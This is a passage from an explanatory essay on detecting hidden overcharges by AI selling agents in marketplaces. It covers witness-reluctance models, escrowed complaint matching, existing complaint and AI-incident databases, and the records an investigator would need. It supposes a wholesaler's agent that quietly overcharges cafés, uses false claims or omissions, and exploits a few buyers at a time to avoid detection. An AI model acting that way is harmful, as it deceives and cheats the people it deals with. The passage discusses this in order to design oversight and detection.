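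Pei and Strulovici model an offender who has two opportunities to offend, each seen by a different witness. Witnesses want to see offences punished but fear retaliation, especially if the accusation fails. They may also have private reasons for wanting the person convicted or acquitted. When the punishment is severe and the judge adds up the charges, the judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse the offender. The offender is therefore safer committing at most one offence.

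This restraint makes the witnesses less reliable. A witness who saw an offence now has reason to think that the other witness saw nothing and will stay silent. A lone report would probably fail and invite retaliation, so the witness is less willing to make one. A witness who saw nothing has more reason to expect the other to accuse, which makes a false report safer. Accusations and silence then reveal less about what happened, and offences become common despite the severe punishment. With more potential witnesses, the judge requires all of them to accuse, and their reports together become less informative.

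Judging each charge separately prevents one witness's report from depending on what another will do. A milder punishment can also help. The judge may then convict after a single accusation, so someone who commits one offence has less reason to avoid a second. This makes witnesses who saw an offence more confident that others did too. The number of offenders falls, but those who remain may commit more offences.

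An escrow that releases only matched reports has the same weakness if wrongdoers know the rule. A wholesaler that exploits only one café at a time will never trigger a match, so the café's report will stay in escrow. Once cafés realise this, they will expect little from depositing a report and will again fear complaining alone. Pei and Strulovici cite a related objection to Callisto, an online platform that matches reports of sexual assault. A human rights technologist warned that it could reinforce the attitude that women need corroboration before anyone believes them.

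How much this matters for hidden overcharges depends on how many cafés the wholesaler needs to exploit. If it makes $300 from each, exploiting only one is hardly worth the trouble, but it can choose how many to exploit. Suppose 1 per cent of victims notice and all of them deposit a report in an escrow that requires two matching reports. The wholesaler can then overcharge 35 cafés with less than a 5 per cent chance of a match. If one direct complaint triggered an investigation and every café that noticed complained, the wholesaler could overcharge only five cafés while keeping the chance of an investigation below 5 per cent.

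With these numbers, the escrow still deters the wholesaler more than direct complaints do if fewer than about one in seven of the cafés that notice the exploitation would complain alone. A marketplace should therefore find out how reluctant its customers are to complain alone before it makes them wait for one another.

It could also combine the better parts of these proposals. A single report would make an inspection more likely but would not count as proof, and random inspections would hide who had made the report. The wholesaler would lose its stake or its place on the marketplace only if an inspection found a specific breach. It could no longer safely exploit one café at a time, because even a single report could lead to an inspection.

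This works for thin cups, which an inspector can measure, but not for a hidden 2 per cent overcharge, which nobody can prove from a single order. Investigators must combine evidence from many orders to prove that. Pei and Strulovici's objection is weaker here if the evidence consists of invoices that software submits automatically, because no café has to decide whether it is safe to complain. The wholesaler can still respond by taking less or by exploiting cafés outside the pool.

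### What existing databases collect

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs the best-known public database of financial complaints. The database has been public since 2012 and lists the company, the product, the problem and the company's response, along with the customer's own account if the customer agrees to publish it. The bureau warns that complaints are not a representative sample and that users should take a company's size into account. The bureau's future has been in doubt since February 2025, when its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work. Even if it were fully operating, it would not cover a café chain's dispute over cups, because it deals with consumers and financial products.

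Public databases of AI incidents have an even higher threshold for inclusion. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw mainly on news reports, and a journalist may write about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but not about an agent that adds 92 cents to the price of a carton of cups. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths and major property damage, but an ordinary overcharge doesn't qualify.

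In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan trace incidents involving agents to the design of the system, its circumstances and the mental demands of the task. To work out which of these contributed, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues want governments to require developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep this information and share it with investigators. They also want governments to set up secure reporting systems and train people to investigate causes. Governments already do all of this in aviation and finance.

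These records would be very useful once somebody suspected the wholesaler's agent. An investigator could read its messages, check its instructions and perhaps rerun it. But an investigation starts only after someone notices an incident, and a subtle overcharge may never be noticed. To find one, the investigator would also need records of deals in which nobody reported a problem.

| What a pool would need | Why | Consumer complaint database | Proposed agent incident records |
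|---|---|---|---|
| All terms offered, including fees and rejected offers | To compare quotes with invoices and see how the price arose | Only if the customer describes them | Likely in the activity logs |
| Comparable deals with other buyers and sellers | To estimate the price without the suspected conduct | No | No |
| Model version and instructions | To group deals by the same agent and rerun it | No | Likely in the system documentation |
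| Messages between the agents | To find false claims and omissions | Only if the customer quotes them | Likely in the activity logs |
| The total number of deals | To turn complaints into a rate | No | No |

The comparable deals also need enough detail to be compared fairly, including order size, date, delivery distance and payment terms. The model version matters because a wholesaler can replace its agent overnight. A pool that combined deals from before and after the change might average an honest agent with an exploitative one and hide the difference.

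The German petrol price reports come closer to what is needed, because every station must submit every price change whether or not anyone complains. But a station posts one price for everybody, while a wholesaler's agent can bargain privately with each café. The reports also contain no conversations and do not identify which software set the price.

A large online marketplace may already hold its traders' offers, messages and completed deals, and could add the model version by requiring agents to declare it. However, it may earn a commission on every overcharge. The NASDAQ case is also discouraging. The National Association of Securities Dealers, the industry body that policed the market, knew of signs of the pricing convention and of pressure on dealers by the summer of 1990 but, according to the SEC, did not take appropriate action. Outside researchers were able to make the pattern public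 four years later because they could get the quotes.

Before a complete system exists, the cafés could have their purchasing agents send every quote and invoice to an independent analyst, with the size and date of the order. The analyst would see the pallet fee immediately and might eventually detect a small excess in the price. Messages contain more sensitive information, such as the most a café would pay, so each café could keep its own message logs and release them only if the prices gave the analyst a reason to ask for them.
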